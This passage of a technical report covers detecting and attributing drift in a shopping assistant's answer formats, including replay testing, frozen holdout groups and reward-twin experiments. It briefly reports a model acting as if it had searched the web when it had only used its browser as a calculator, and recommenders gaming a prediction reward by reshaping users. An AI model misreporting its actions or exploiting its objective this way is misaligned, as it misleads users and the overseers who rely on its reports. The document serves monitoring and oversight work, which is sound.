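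Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false, known as the *false discovery rate*. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing ever changes, a method that sometimes gives false alarms will eventually give one, and its false discovery rate will then be 100%. They propose limiting the false discovery rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. A shop that accepts a rate of 10% over an expected 50 weeks would set the limit at 0.2% per week.

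The procedure runs an e-detector for each feature and ranks the results. With 90 detectors and a limit of α, a single detector must reach 90/α to raise an alarm on its own, but ten can raise alarms together if each reaches 9/α. This suits presentation formats because redesigning a table is likely to change its layout, order and highlighting at once. Analysts should therefore expect one redesign to set off several alarms.

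### Seasons, releases and a baseline that moves

Comparing whole weeks removes the difference between weekdays and weekends, but not the back-to-school rush. Public-health agencies face the same problem with influenza. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how the UK Health Security Agency's system predicts each week's cases from the previous five years, using a straight-line trend and a seasonal pattern. It gives less weight to past outbreaks so that they don't make a new one look normal.

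Few chat assistants have kept the same formats for five years, so a shop can rarely copy this. Including a trend in the baseline can also hide slow drift. If the share of comparisons has risen by 0.2 points a week for a year, the baseline will predict the next 0.2-point rise, and the monitor won't flag it.

A moving-average baseline has the same flaw. Suppose the analyst compares each week's phone share with the average of the previous four weeks. During the steady rise, the gap never exceeds 0.5 points. The standard error of that comparison is 1 point, so *z* never exceeds the allowance of 0.5 and the CUSUM stays at zero. After a year, the share has risen by more than ten points without an alarm.

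Disease surveillance systems often leave a gap between the baseline and the week they test. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* used a one-week gap for some of its methods, and the procedure described in *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection* ignores the most recent data when it fits the baseline. In the phone example, a one-week gap would raise the largest difference only from 0.5 to 0.7 points, while an eight-week gap would raise it to 2.1. The gap needs to be long enough for the slowest drift that matters to show up.

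A fixed baseline doesn't absorb the drift it is meant to detect, but it goes out of date. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) shows both problems in simulated radio monitoring. A model that kept adapting came to treat a rogue transmitter as background, while a model frozen during the intrusion went out of date as the true background changed. Extrapolating the background's recent trend helped the model recover after an ordinary intrusion. But when the rogue signal grew slowly, the model extrapolated that growth too and ended up further off than the frozen version.

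The sensible compromise is to keep two baselines. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which monitors quantum communication links for attacks, compares recent data with both the preceding period and the original installation. The second comparison eventually catches slow attacks that the first can miss. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, also compares each run with baselines over two windows, partly because scores can decay very gradually. For the laptop shop, one baseline could be a particular month, such as January, and the other could be a month-long period ending eight weeks ago.

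Planned releases need their own check, since the shop knows the date in advance. *RADE* (2026) recommends running every update on a permanent set of requests as well as a fresh one, and counting the requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. Applied to formats, this count can reveal changes that don't affect the mix. If 10% of requests switch from lists to comparisons and another 10% switch from comparisons to lists, a fifth of the answers have changed but the mix is the same. The update may be an improvement even if the count is high, but the comparison shows which answers someone should inspect.

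Another check is to send a random part of live traffic to the new version. Lindon and Malek show why this also accounts for seasonal variation. If each version gets half of the traffic and both have the same format policy, the next comparison is equally likely to come from either version, whether it is a quiet Tuesday or the first day of a sale. The analyst can therefore run the sequential test on which version produced each comparison, without modelling the season.

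After approving a release, the shop can restart its CUSUM charts from the new level. It should also keep the January baseline, because ten releases that each add one point add ten points in total, even if no single increase seemed to warrant an alarm.

The shop needs enough human-coded screens to notice when its coder changes. Li tested how many human-labelled examples are needed to detect a change of judge. The test used a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 examples and one check for every 20 new items, Li detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 examples and one check for every five new items, Li detected it in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

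### Which way the mix has moved

Distances give the size of a change but not its direction. To find out whether the assistant has moved toward formats that serve its objective, the analyst can multiply each format's change in share by its lift and add up the results:

*D* = Σ (change in share of format *f*) × (lift of format *f* on the objective)

Suppose the objective is purchases, and lift is the number of extra purchases per 1,000 customers compared with the plain list:

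| Format | Old share | New share | Change | Lift | Change × lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Highlighted comparison | 30% | 45% | +0.15 | +3 | +0.45 |
| Picture grid | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −2 | +0.10 |

The total is +0.55, so the new mix should produce about 0.55 more purchases per 1,000 customers than the old one if the lifts stay the same. The choice of reference format doesn't affect the total, because the changes in share add up to zero. Showing everyone the comparison would have added 2.5 purchases per 1,000, so the gain from the drift is 22% of what was available.

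Biologists use the same sum to describe natural selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that multiplying each type's change in frequency by its value for some trait, then adding the results, gives the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. For formats, a positive *D* means that those with higher lift tended to spread. Very different changes can give the same total, so the analyst should report the separate terms too. The equation also doesn't identify causes. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that a third factor may drive both the trait and the success. In the shop, designers might have cut back the picture grid because photos were missing, and *D* would be positive even if training had no effect.

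Each context needs its own sum, weighted by its share of customers. In the example of students and office buyers, the overall mix didn't change, so the overall *D* is zero. But if the comparison's lift is +4 for students and −2 for office buyers, the changes of +15 and −15 points give a weighted *D* of +0.45. The assistant has learned which customers to show comparisons to, and that change isn't visible in the overall mix.

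The lifts have to come from randomised display, either directly or through the propensity weights described earlier. In the table of phone and desktop users, the raw purchase rates differed by 3.2 points although the true lift was zero. With those raw rates, a rise in comparisons from 30% to 70% would give a *D* of about +13 purchases per 1,000, when the true value is zero.

A second reason applies even when all the customers are alike. A learning system moves toward formats that happened to do well in its logs. If the analyst estimates lift from the same logs, a lucky run of sales raises both a format's share and its measured lift, so *D* comes out positive almost automatically. This could happen in practice, because Thompson sampling can give most of the traffic to one of two identical formats. The safest estimates of lift come from randomised sessions that the system didn't train on.

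Such estimates need a lot of data. Suppose the purchase rates behind the table, 3.0% for the list, 3.3% for the comparison and 2.8% for the grid, each came from 10,000 randomised customers. The 95% interval for *D* would run from −0.09 to 1.19, and the shop would need about 14,000 customers per format to exclude zero. A shop may therefore be certain that its mix has changed long before it can tell whether *D* is positive or negative.

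Even a precise positive value of *D* doesn't establish harm, because *D*, like the objective, counts an extra sale the same whether the table informed the customer or the box hurried them into buying.

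## Separating the system's change from changes in users and content

The overall share of comparisons may rise because the policy changed or only because different people are using the assistant. Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates, since one country can have a higher rate than another just because its people are older. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the solution that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Her method splits the difference between two rates into a part due to the make-up of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group, and it can be applied to formats almost unchanged.

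### Splitting the change in two

Suppose the shop compares two periods and finds this:

| Device | Share of sessions, old | Share of sessions, new | Comparisons, old | Comparisons, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 60% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Phone | 40% | 60% | 35% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 20% | 31% |

The overall share of comparisons has risen by 11 points. Customers have moved toward phones, where comparisons were already common, and the policy now shows comparisons more often on phones.

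Let *w* be a context's share of sessions and *p* the probability of a comparison in that context, with a dash for the new period. The overall share is Σ *wp*, so the change is Σ *w*′*p*′ − Σ *wp*. Adding and subtracting Σ *w*′*p*, the share that the old policy would have produced with the new contexts, gives

change = Σ (*w*′ − *w*)*p* + Σ *w*′(*p*′ − *p*)

The first sum is the context part and the second is the policy part. The old policy would have shown comparisons in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 25% of the new sessions, so the context part is 5 points and the policy part is the other 6.

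But the analyst could just as well have changed the policy first. The new policy would have shown comparisons in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 45% = 24% of the old sessions. The policy part is then 4 points, and the context part is 7. The two orders give different answers because 2 of the 11 points needed both changes. Phones gained 20 points of traffic and comparisons gained 10 points on phones, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The calculation assigns those 2 points to whichever change comes second. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports this interaction separately. In this example, it gives 5 points for contexts, 4 for policy and 2 for the interaction.

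Averaging the two orders gives 6 points for contexts and 5 for policy. Kitagawa's two-part formula reaches the same result directly, by using the average of the old and new values as weights:

context part = Σ (*w*′ − *w*) × (*p* + *p*′)/2

policy part = Σ (*p*′ − *p*) × (*w* + *w*′)/2

The average suits a regular report because it treats both causes alike, but the other figures have more definite meanings. If the shop restored the old policy today, the share of comparisons would fall by 6 points. If its customers had kept their old devices, the new policy would have raised the share by 4 points. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, found that the choice of scheme can change even a study's qualitative findings. An analyst should therefore choose a scheme before seeing the results and publish all four shares (20%, 25%, 24% and 31%) alongside it.

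Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which fits a regression to each group or period and can therefore handle numerical contexts, such as a customer's budget. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it matches Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no, the contexts are categories and the regression is ordinary linear regression. Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions in the table, so a shop could let an outsider check the calculation without sharing customers' records. With 10,000 independent sessions in each period, the 95% interval for the 5-point policy part would be about plus or minus 1.1 points.

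### Splitting it among several causes

A shop will usually want to separate its customers from its products too. With three components (customers, available content and policy) there are six orders in which to replace old values with new ones. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, gives each component its average contribution over all the orders. For *n* components, the value for component *j* is

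φ(*j*) = Σ [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*T* with *j*) − *v*(*T*)]

where *T* runs over every set of the other components, |*T*| is the number of components in it, and *v*(*T*) is the share of comparisons when only the components in *T* have their new values. With two components this is the simple average of 6 and 5 points above. The values always add up to the total change, and a component that hasn't changed gets zero.

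The components may also affect one another. Back-to-school season may bring more students, who use phones more than office buyers do. The proportion of phones then rises even if each kind of customer uses phones as much as before, and counting devices and customers as separate causes would hide this. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, meaning its distribution given its direct causes. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and averages each replacement's effect over the possible orders. In this example, the mechanism that links customers to devices hasn't changed, so the method attributes the extra phones to the change in the mix of customers.

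The Amazon researchers tested this on simulated data in which one variable was the sum of one to four others plus noise. They shifted a random selection of the variables by a known amount and checked whether the method recovered each one's contribution. When they learned the mechanisms by linear regression, the estimates were close to the truth for shifts of every size tested. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, did worse as the shifts grew, and more data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The simulated relationships were linear, which gave linear regression an advantage it wouldn't have on data from a real shop. A learned format policy is rarely that simple, so the results for boosted trees are the better guide.

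Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to a real difference, between how many men and how many women earned over $50,000 in the 1994 US census data. They used 30,718 records and a graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. This result can't be checked against a known correct answer, and it depends on the graph, which the researchers built partly from statistical tests and partly from their own knowledge. They acknowledge that the contributions can't be determined from the data if the correct graph can't be.

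Random variation makes even an unchanged mechanism seem to contribute something. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest first testing each mechanism for a change, then pooling the data for any where the test finds no change. The number of calculations needed for Shapley values also grows quickly as variables are added. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley values with a method that changes mechanisms in causal order, causes before effects. With nine explanatory variables, the causal-order method needs nine combinations of old and new mechanisms, while Shapley values need 1,024. In the shop, contexts come before the choice of format, so the causal-order method attributes 5 points to contexts and 6 to policy.

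This arithmetic doesn't establish what caused a component to change. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain the growth of services in national economies, calls its results accounting allocations rather than estimates of causal mechanisms. The same caution applies to formats. Unlike an economist, however, a shop can run the old version of its format policy on new customers, because the policy is software, instead of estimating what that version would have done.

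### Replay: running old and new versions on the same contexts

A replay takes stored contexts from both periods and runs both versions of the policy on each set. For the shop above, the results would be:

| | Old contexts | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20% | 25% |
| New policy | 24% | 31% |

Differences between rows show the effect of the policy, and differences between columns show the effect of the contexts. These are the same four quantities as before, but replay uses everything in the stored context, while the earlier table used only the device, and this can change the conclusion. Suppose the old policy showed comparisons to 15% of new phone customers and 55% of returning ones. With equal numbers of each, the share on phones is 35%. If returning customers grow to three quarters of phone sessions, the share rises to 45% without any change to the policy. An analyst who sorted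 sessions only by device would attribute 5 of the 11 points to the policy. In a replay, the old policy would produce 31% on the new contexts, and the policy part would be zero.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, carried out a replay of this kind with image generators. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts, and randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts automatically. Afterwards they ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and for ordinary DALL-E 3 through both models. The outcome was the similarity between the generated picture and the target, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Compared with DALL-E 2 and its own prompts, the scores were higher by these amounts:

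| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement came from the model and half from people's prompts, but this split comes from changing the model first. Changing the prompts first attributes only 0.0020 to the prompts, which could easily be chance (p = .56), and 0.0144 to the model. Averaging the two orders attributes about 70% of the improvement to the model. The two orders give such different results because the longer, more detailed prompts helped only a model that could follow them.

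A replay needs the complete old system, including any hidden steps between the user and the model. In the third group of this experiment, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage over DALL-E 2. A shop that saved its language model but not the code that edits customers' requests would be replaying a different assistant. If a provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can still run the new one on old contexts. That gives it three of the four cells, which is enough to calculate the split that assigns 4 points to policy and 7 to contexts, but not the average.

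The replay must also use the original content. If the shop replays a January request against the June catalogue, the assistant may choose a table because the June laptops have more specifications. The shop therefore needs the prices, stock, photos, search results and list of eligible formats from the time of the request. A format that designers added between January and June needs separate treatment, because the old policy was not trained on when to show it.

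Because outputs are random, two identical assistants that each have a 35% chance of answering a request with a comparison will disagree on about 46% of requests, so a count of changed answers is weak evidence that the system changed. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt and averaged the scores. They also reran all the prompts at the same time, including those for the original model, in case either model had changed since the experiment. If a recommender can calculate its probabilities, the analyst can average those instead of random draws.

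OpenAI has used replay on a much larger scale to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, the replay usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. But the team badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2.

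To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The gap between that replay and real use measures how faithful the replay is, because it can't come from a change in users. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A shop should run the same check before it trusts any of the four cells. If the new policy produces 28% comparisons when replayed on the new contexts, but customers saw 31%, the replay is off by 3 points, which is more than half of the policy part it is meant to measure.

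Assistants that use tools are harder to replay because their answers depend on databases and websites that keep changing. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to live services. When a model was shown a real run and an imitated one and had to judge which was real, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. The tests covered misbehaviour and realism rather than formats, but a laptop-shopping assistant that looks up stock and prices would need similar help.

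Replaying one answer at a time also keeps the old assistant's earlier answers in the conversation. If those answers used tables, the new assistant may copy them for consistency, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. The shop can check for this by replaying opening requests separately. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their early tests when they simulated several turns, but format seems more likely than most kinds of misbehaviour to carry over from one answer to the next.

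### When the system changes its own contexts

In the image experiment, people given DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The models were assigned at random, so DALL-E 3 caused this difference. Giving people DALL-E 3 therefore caused the whole improvement of 0.0164, including the part that a replay would attribute to context. Similarly, if a shop assistant's comparisons work well on phones, phone customers may come back more often, in which case the assistant would have caused some of the 20-point rise in phone sessions.

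*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be good, and the paper gives the example of a collision warning that helps drivers avoid crashes. But a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve either by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

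The researchers simulated a news service with several types of user. A small neural network chose the kind of article to put at the top and was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. How often users visited depended on how much they liked the top article, and seeing a topic at the top always increased their interest in it. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with population-based training, which trains many recommenders in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best.

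Population-based training raised the recommenders' accuracy faster than ordinary training did. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, the service's users were typically all of one type. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

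The researchers built both feedback effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are in real services. But it shows that changing the training method can make a system exploit them more, even when the measure of success stays the same. Ordinary training updated each recommender based on its latest prediction, while the contest between recommenders also rewarded those whose earlier choices had left them with more predictable users. A company that runs several format policies for a month and keeps the one with the most sales would be holding a similar contest.

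Krueger and colleagues tried moving the competing recommenders between groups of users so that none would benefit from its own influence, a remedy they call context swapping. It didn't work well in the news service, though it did in two simpler tests. In one of those tests, learners that were supposed to optimize only for the present step chose between a small gain now and a larger one on the next step.

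Replay can't detect feedback of this kind, because it accepts the new contexts as given. A better approach is to choose a random group of customers at the start, serve them with a frozen policy throughout, and compare them with everyone else. Suppose the frozen group also began with 40% of its sessions on phones but has reached only 50%, while other customers have reached 60%. The old policy would then show comparisons in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 35% = 22.5% of the frozen group's sessions. The 11-point rise now has three parts:

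| Policy and contexts | Comparisons | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old contexts | 20% | – | – |
| Old policy, frozen group's new contexts | 22.5% | +2.5 | Outside trends |
| Old policy, other customers' new contexts | 25% | +2.5 | Customers' response to the updated policy |
| New policy, other customers' new contexts | 31% | +6 | The updated policy itself |

The updates to the policy are responsible for 8.5 points, although the replay alone put the policy part at 6 at most. (The frozen policy influences its customers too, so the comparison measures the effect of updating the policy, not of having an assistant.)

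Twitter kept a group of this kind for years. When it introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to measure how much personalisation changed the reach of politicians' posts. In Canada, personalisation increased the reach of Liberal politicians by 43% and of Conservatives by 167%. The chronological feed followed a fixed rule rather than an old learned policy, but it served the same purpose.

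People in the two groups also affected each other in that experiment, which is the main weakness of frozen groups. Users with the old feed still saw posts that users with the new feed had chosen to share, so Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effects. In the shop, suppliers are the most likely to carry effects between groups. If laptop makers learn that the "top pick" box goes to machines with long specification sheets, they will write longer sheets, and customers in both groups will see them. This would look like an outside trend because it would appear in the frozen group too. To measure this effect, the shop would have to randomise by product category or market, so that some suppliers deal only with the frozen policy.

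Data can leak between groups as well. In a large test on a real recommender, Brennan (2023), *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found that comparisons were distorted when algorithms trained on each other's data. A frozen policy no longer learns, but the current policy might still train on the frozen group's sessions, including formats it would no longer try itself. Leaving those sessions out of training avoids this. Brennan notes that dividing the data leaves each algorithm less to learn from, though the loss is small if the frozen group is 1% of customers.

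A shop that didn't set up a frozen group in time can still test for feedback by alternating formats. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, note that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish drift caused by a model from drift from outside. Their method divides cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction for a set period, and then swaps the predictions. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a certain prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. The effect was easier to detect when the periods were longer and less of the traffic was left to the ordinary model. The shop could show comparisons to phone customers in one region and lists to those in another, swap the formats every month, and count how many phone customers return.

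The evidence for this method comes from artificial data and from real datasets with artificial feedback, and none of it concerns formats. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs without feedback, even though the significance level was 1%. A positive result would therefore justify setting up a frozen group, but not a firm conclusion about the assistant.

Users and content can also change the policy. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary campaign that boosts certain content can have lasting effects, because the recommender learns from people's responses and keeps showing more of that content after the campaign ends. If the shop forced comparisons onto every page during an April sale, the assistant could favour comparisons after the sale ended. A replay would correctly show that the policy had changed, but not whether it would have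 changed in the same way without the sale or with a different objective. To find out, the shop would have to retrain the policy under those conditions.

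## Testing whether the objective caused the change

A replay can show that June's assistant answers January's requests with more comparisons than January's assistant did, but it can't show why. The shop may have trained the new version on a reward that favours comparisons. It may also have switched to another base model (the general model that a company trains further for its own use), added example answers full of tables, rewritten the system prompt or introduced a bug. Or a designer may have asked for more comparisons.

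The table lists five tests that can separate the objective from these other causes, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release timeline | Causes that began after the rise | Everything that changed in the same release |
| Scoring the same content in two formats | A direct preference for the format in the reward | Whether training acted on a preference |
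| Following formats through training | Stages of training in which the share didn't move | Other changes within the stage where it did |
| Training twins that differ only in the reward | The base model, example answers, prompt and design | Chance, and faults in the reward's own data |
| Removing the suspected reward term | A coincidence, if the share falls back | Habits that outlast the reward |

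### Lining up the dates

An analyst can use the version numbers in the shop's log to see how the share of comparisons moved before and after each change. If the share began to rise on 3 March and the shop started rewarding purchases on 20 March, the reward didn't start the rise. If only the system prompt changed on 3 March, the analyst can restore the old prompt in a replay and see whether the share falls. The page template and the menu of formats are just as easy to swap, since none of these swaps requires training.

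Dates help much less when changes overlap. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. The company eventually found three causes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug, and an instruction in the system prompt to give less verbose answers. Each affected different traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company couldn't reproduce the problem in its own use of the tool or in its tests. A shop can make its timeline more useful by releasing changes a week or two apart and plotting each version and type of customer separately. But a new assistant model usually comes with new data and a new reward at the same time, so dates can't separate their effects.

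### Scoring the same content in two formats

If the reward caused the shift, it should usually be higher for a comparison than for a list with the same content. The edited pairs that Zhang and colleagues used can test for this, but their win rates don't show how large a preference is. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, instead define a score gap for each request *x*, using the same words with and without Markdown:

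Δ(*x*) = *r*(*x*, formatted answer) − *r*(*x*, plain answer)

The size of the gap matters because, as explained earlier, a constant bonus *b* can multiply the odds of a format by at most exp(*b*/η), where η is the weight on staying close to the starting model. Raising a format's share from 30% to 60% multiplies its odds by 3.5, which takes a bonus of about 1.25η. If η is 0.1 and the average gap is 0.02, this reward could raise the share to only about 34%, so most of the rise must have another source. This check is rough because it assumes that the answers are otherwise equally good and that the bonus is the same for every request.

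Stripping out markup works for bold text, but turning a list of laptops into a table also changes some of the words. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a model to rewrite those reviews so that they began with a different kind of letter. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but the model had also corrected the typos, so the rise can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

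Their solution is to rewrite twice. When the model changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, which is that the first letter had no effect. For answers that start as lists, the shop would calculate

effect of the table = average of [*r*(list rewritten as a table) − *r*(that table rewritten as a list)]

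Across the full set of reviews, this estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved away from zero. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

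The method relies on the rewriter making the same side changes in both directions. If it drops explanations when it makes a table, the comparison is still fair because the second list will lack them too. But adding friendly linking sentences only when it makes a list would bias the comparison. The side changes must also affect the score by the same amount in either format.

An objective based on real purchases has no model score to audit, so the lift from randomised display is used instead. In either case, a gap of zero doesn't completely rule out the objective as the cause. A reward for longer answers could increase the number of tables if the assistant tends to use tables whenever it writes more. Reber and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to the behaviour of an assistant trained with that model.

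### Following formats through training

Companies usually save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. An analyst can send the same requests to each checkpoint to find the stage at which a format began to spread.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this for lists. They trained five reward models on the same human preferences. Each model had first been trained on general text with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of text used. They then trained a small assistant with each reward model. The share of answers with lists rose to about 50% for three of the five assistants, and also for an assistant trained on the average of all five scores.

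The rise happened during reinforcement learning, so the base model and the example answers can't explain it on their own. Someone searching the preference data would not have predicted it either, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The assistants were small by current standards, but this is the closest published case to the format drift this report covers.

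Reward training doesn't always add formatting, though. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Over ten essays of about 1,000 words, the base version produced 28 Markdown features and the trained version produced five. That training also included example answers, so the reward may not have caused the fall. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model, to separate the training stages. Habits the model had learned from example answers sometimes grew and sometimes shrank during the later stages, but generally didn't disappear. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen.

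If comparisons become more common only during reinforcement learning, analysts have good reason to suspect the reward. But the requests used in that stage may also have changed, and most rewards have several parts. The developer has to retrain the model to find out which part matters.

### Training twins that differ only in the reward

*Twins* are copies of a system that a company trains in the same way except for one ingredient. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained four of them on mathematics problems. Their reward came from a model that predicted whether an answer was correct. An audit had found that it was biased against long answers: among answers to the same problem with the same result, longer ones tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.43). The four runs had the same starting model, scoring model, data order and settings, and differed only in how much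 of a correction for length the reward included:

| Strength of the correction | Change in answer length |
|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% |
| 16% | −4.2% |
| 34% | +12.8% |
| 56% | +33.6% |

Length rose with each increase in the correction, which is stronger evidence than a single pair would give. The runs lasted between 87 and 257 training steps, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain why the direction reversed. Accuracy changed along with length, and Li and colleagues conclude that they can't identify what the most strongly corrected model had learned. Comparing twins can show that a reward changed an assistant's answers without explaining why the new answers scored better.

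*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ordinary chat. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,171 tokens on one benchmark. Training with a standard reward raised the average to 2,343, while training with a reward that discouraged needless length left it at 1,178. The model trained with the second reward still improved its benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so it didn't need the extra length to do well. Both studies concern length, and nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on tables or highlighting.

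For the laptop shop, suppose a replay on the same requests gives 30% comparisons for January's assistant and 60% for June's. The June reward is the sum of a quality score and a new bonus for purchases. The shop trains two kinds of twin from June's base model, with the same example answers, the same requests in the same order, and the same settings. One kind gets the full reward and the other gets only the quality score. The shop then sends 1,000 stored requests to every twin, and also to the model as it stood just before reward training. If the quality score is indifferent to format, each possible cause predicts a different set of results:

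| True cause of the rise | Before reward training | Full reward | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase bonus | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| New base model or example answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New system prompt | 60%, or 30% with the old prompt | 60%, or 30% with the old prompt | 60%, or 30% with the old prompt |
| Bug or designer's rule in the page software | 30%, but 60% on screen | 30%, but 60% on screen | 30%, but 60% on screen |
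| Bug that loses sales made after a list | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The purchase bonus caused the rise whether the sales records were accurate or missing some sales, so both explanations lead to the same predictions. To tell them apart, the shop would have to correct the sales records and train another twin on them.

Training the same twin again with a different random seed gives a slightly different assistant. Suppose the share of comparisons varies between such repeats with a standard deviation of eight points. With three twins of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 18 points, so the test could detect an effect of 30 points but not one of 10. Using ten of each would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 7.5 points. Testing each twin on more requests would barely help, because the sampling error with 1,000 requests is already about 1.5 points.

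The published evidence on this variation is thin and mixed. Li and colleagues trained three copies under one condition, with the same recorded seed settings, and answers became 2% to 7% shorter. But that condition used a yes-or-no version of the reward, which they had designed to keep length stable. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists reached about 50% of answers with only three of the five reward models, which is a reason not to rely on one pair.

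Sometimes the suspected cause is a bias inside a reward model, which the shop can't delete as it could a purchase bonus. Sun and colleagues offer a possible workaround. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the ten features that responded most reliably to Markdown, then switched those features off while the model scored answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the part of a benchmark where style is most misleading. The shop could train one twin on the original scores and the other on the edited ones, though nobody has shown that this removes a preference for tables.

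Twins take less compute for a recommender that chooses from a small menu, because its model is small. But a bandit collects its own data while it runs, so each twin needs its own group of customers.

### Removing the reward term

The most direct test is to remove the suspected term from the real system's reward, continue training and track the share of comparisons. If the share falls, and rises again when the shop restores the term, coincidence is very unlikely.

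A share that stays high is much harder to interpret. When the bonus is zero, exp(*b*/η) is one, so the best policy has the same odds of a comparison as the model the penalty is anchored to. If the shop anchors the training to January's model, the share should return to 30%. If it continues training June's model and anchors to that, nothing in the training lowers the share from 60%, even if the bonus caused the whole rise. The shop should therefore retrain from a copy made before the bonus and use the same example answers as before, because answers written by the June assistant would reintroduce the extra comparisons.

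A bandit can also be slow to respond to a change of objective. If the shop switches from purchases to satisfaction but keeps the old counts, the bandit will keep choosing the comparison format most often until new data outweighs the old.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

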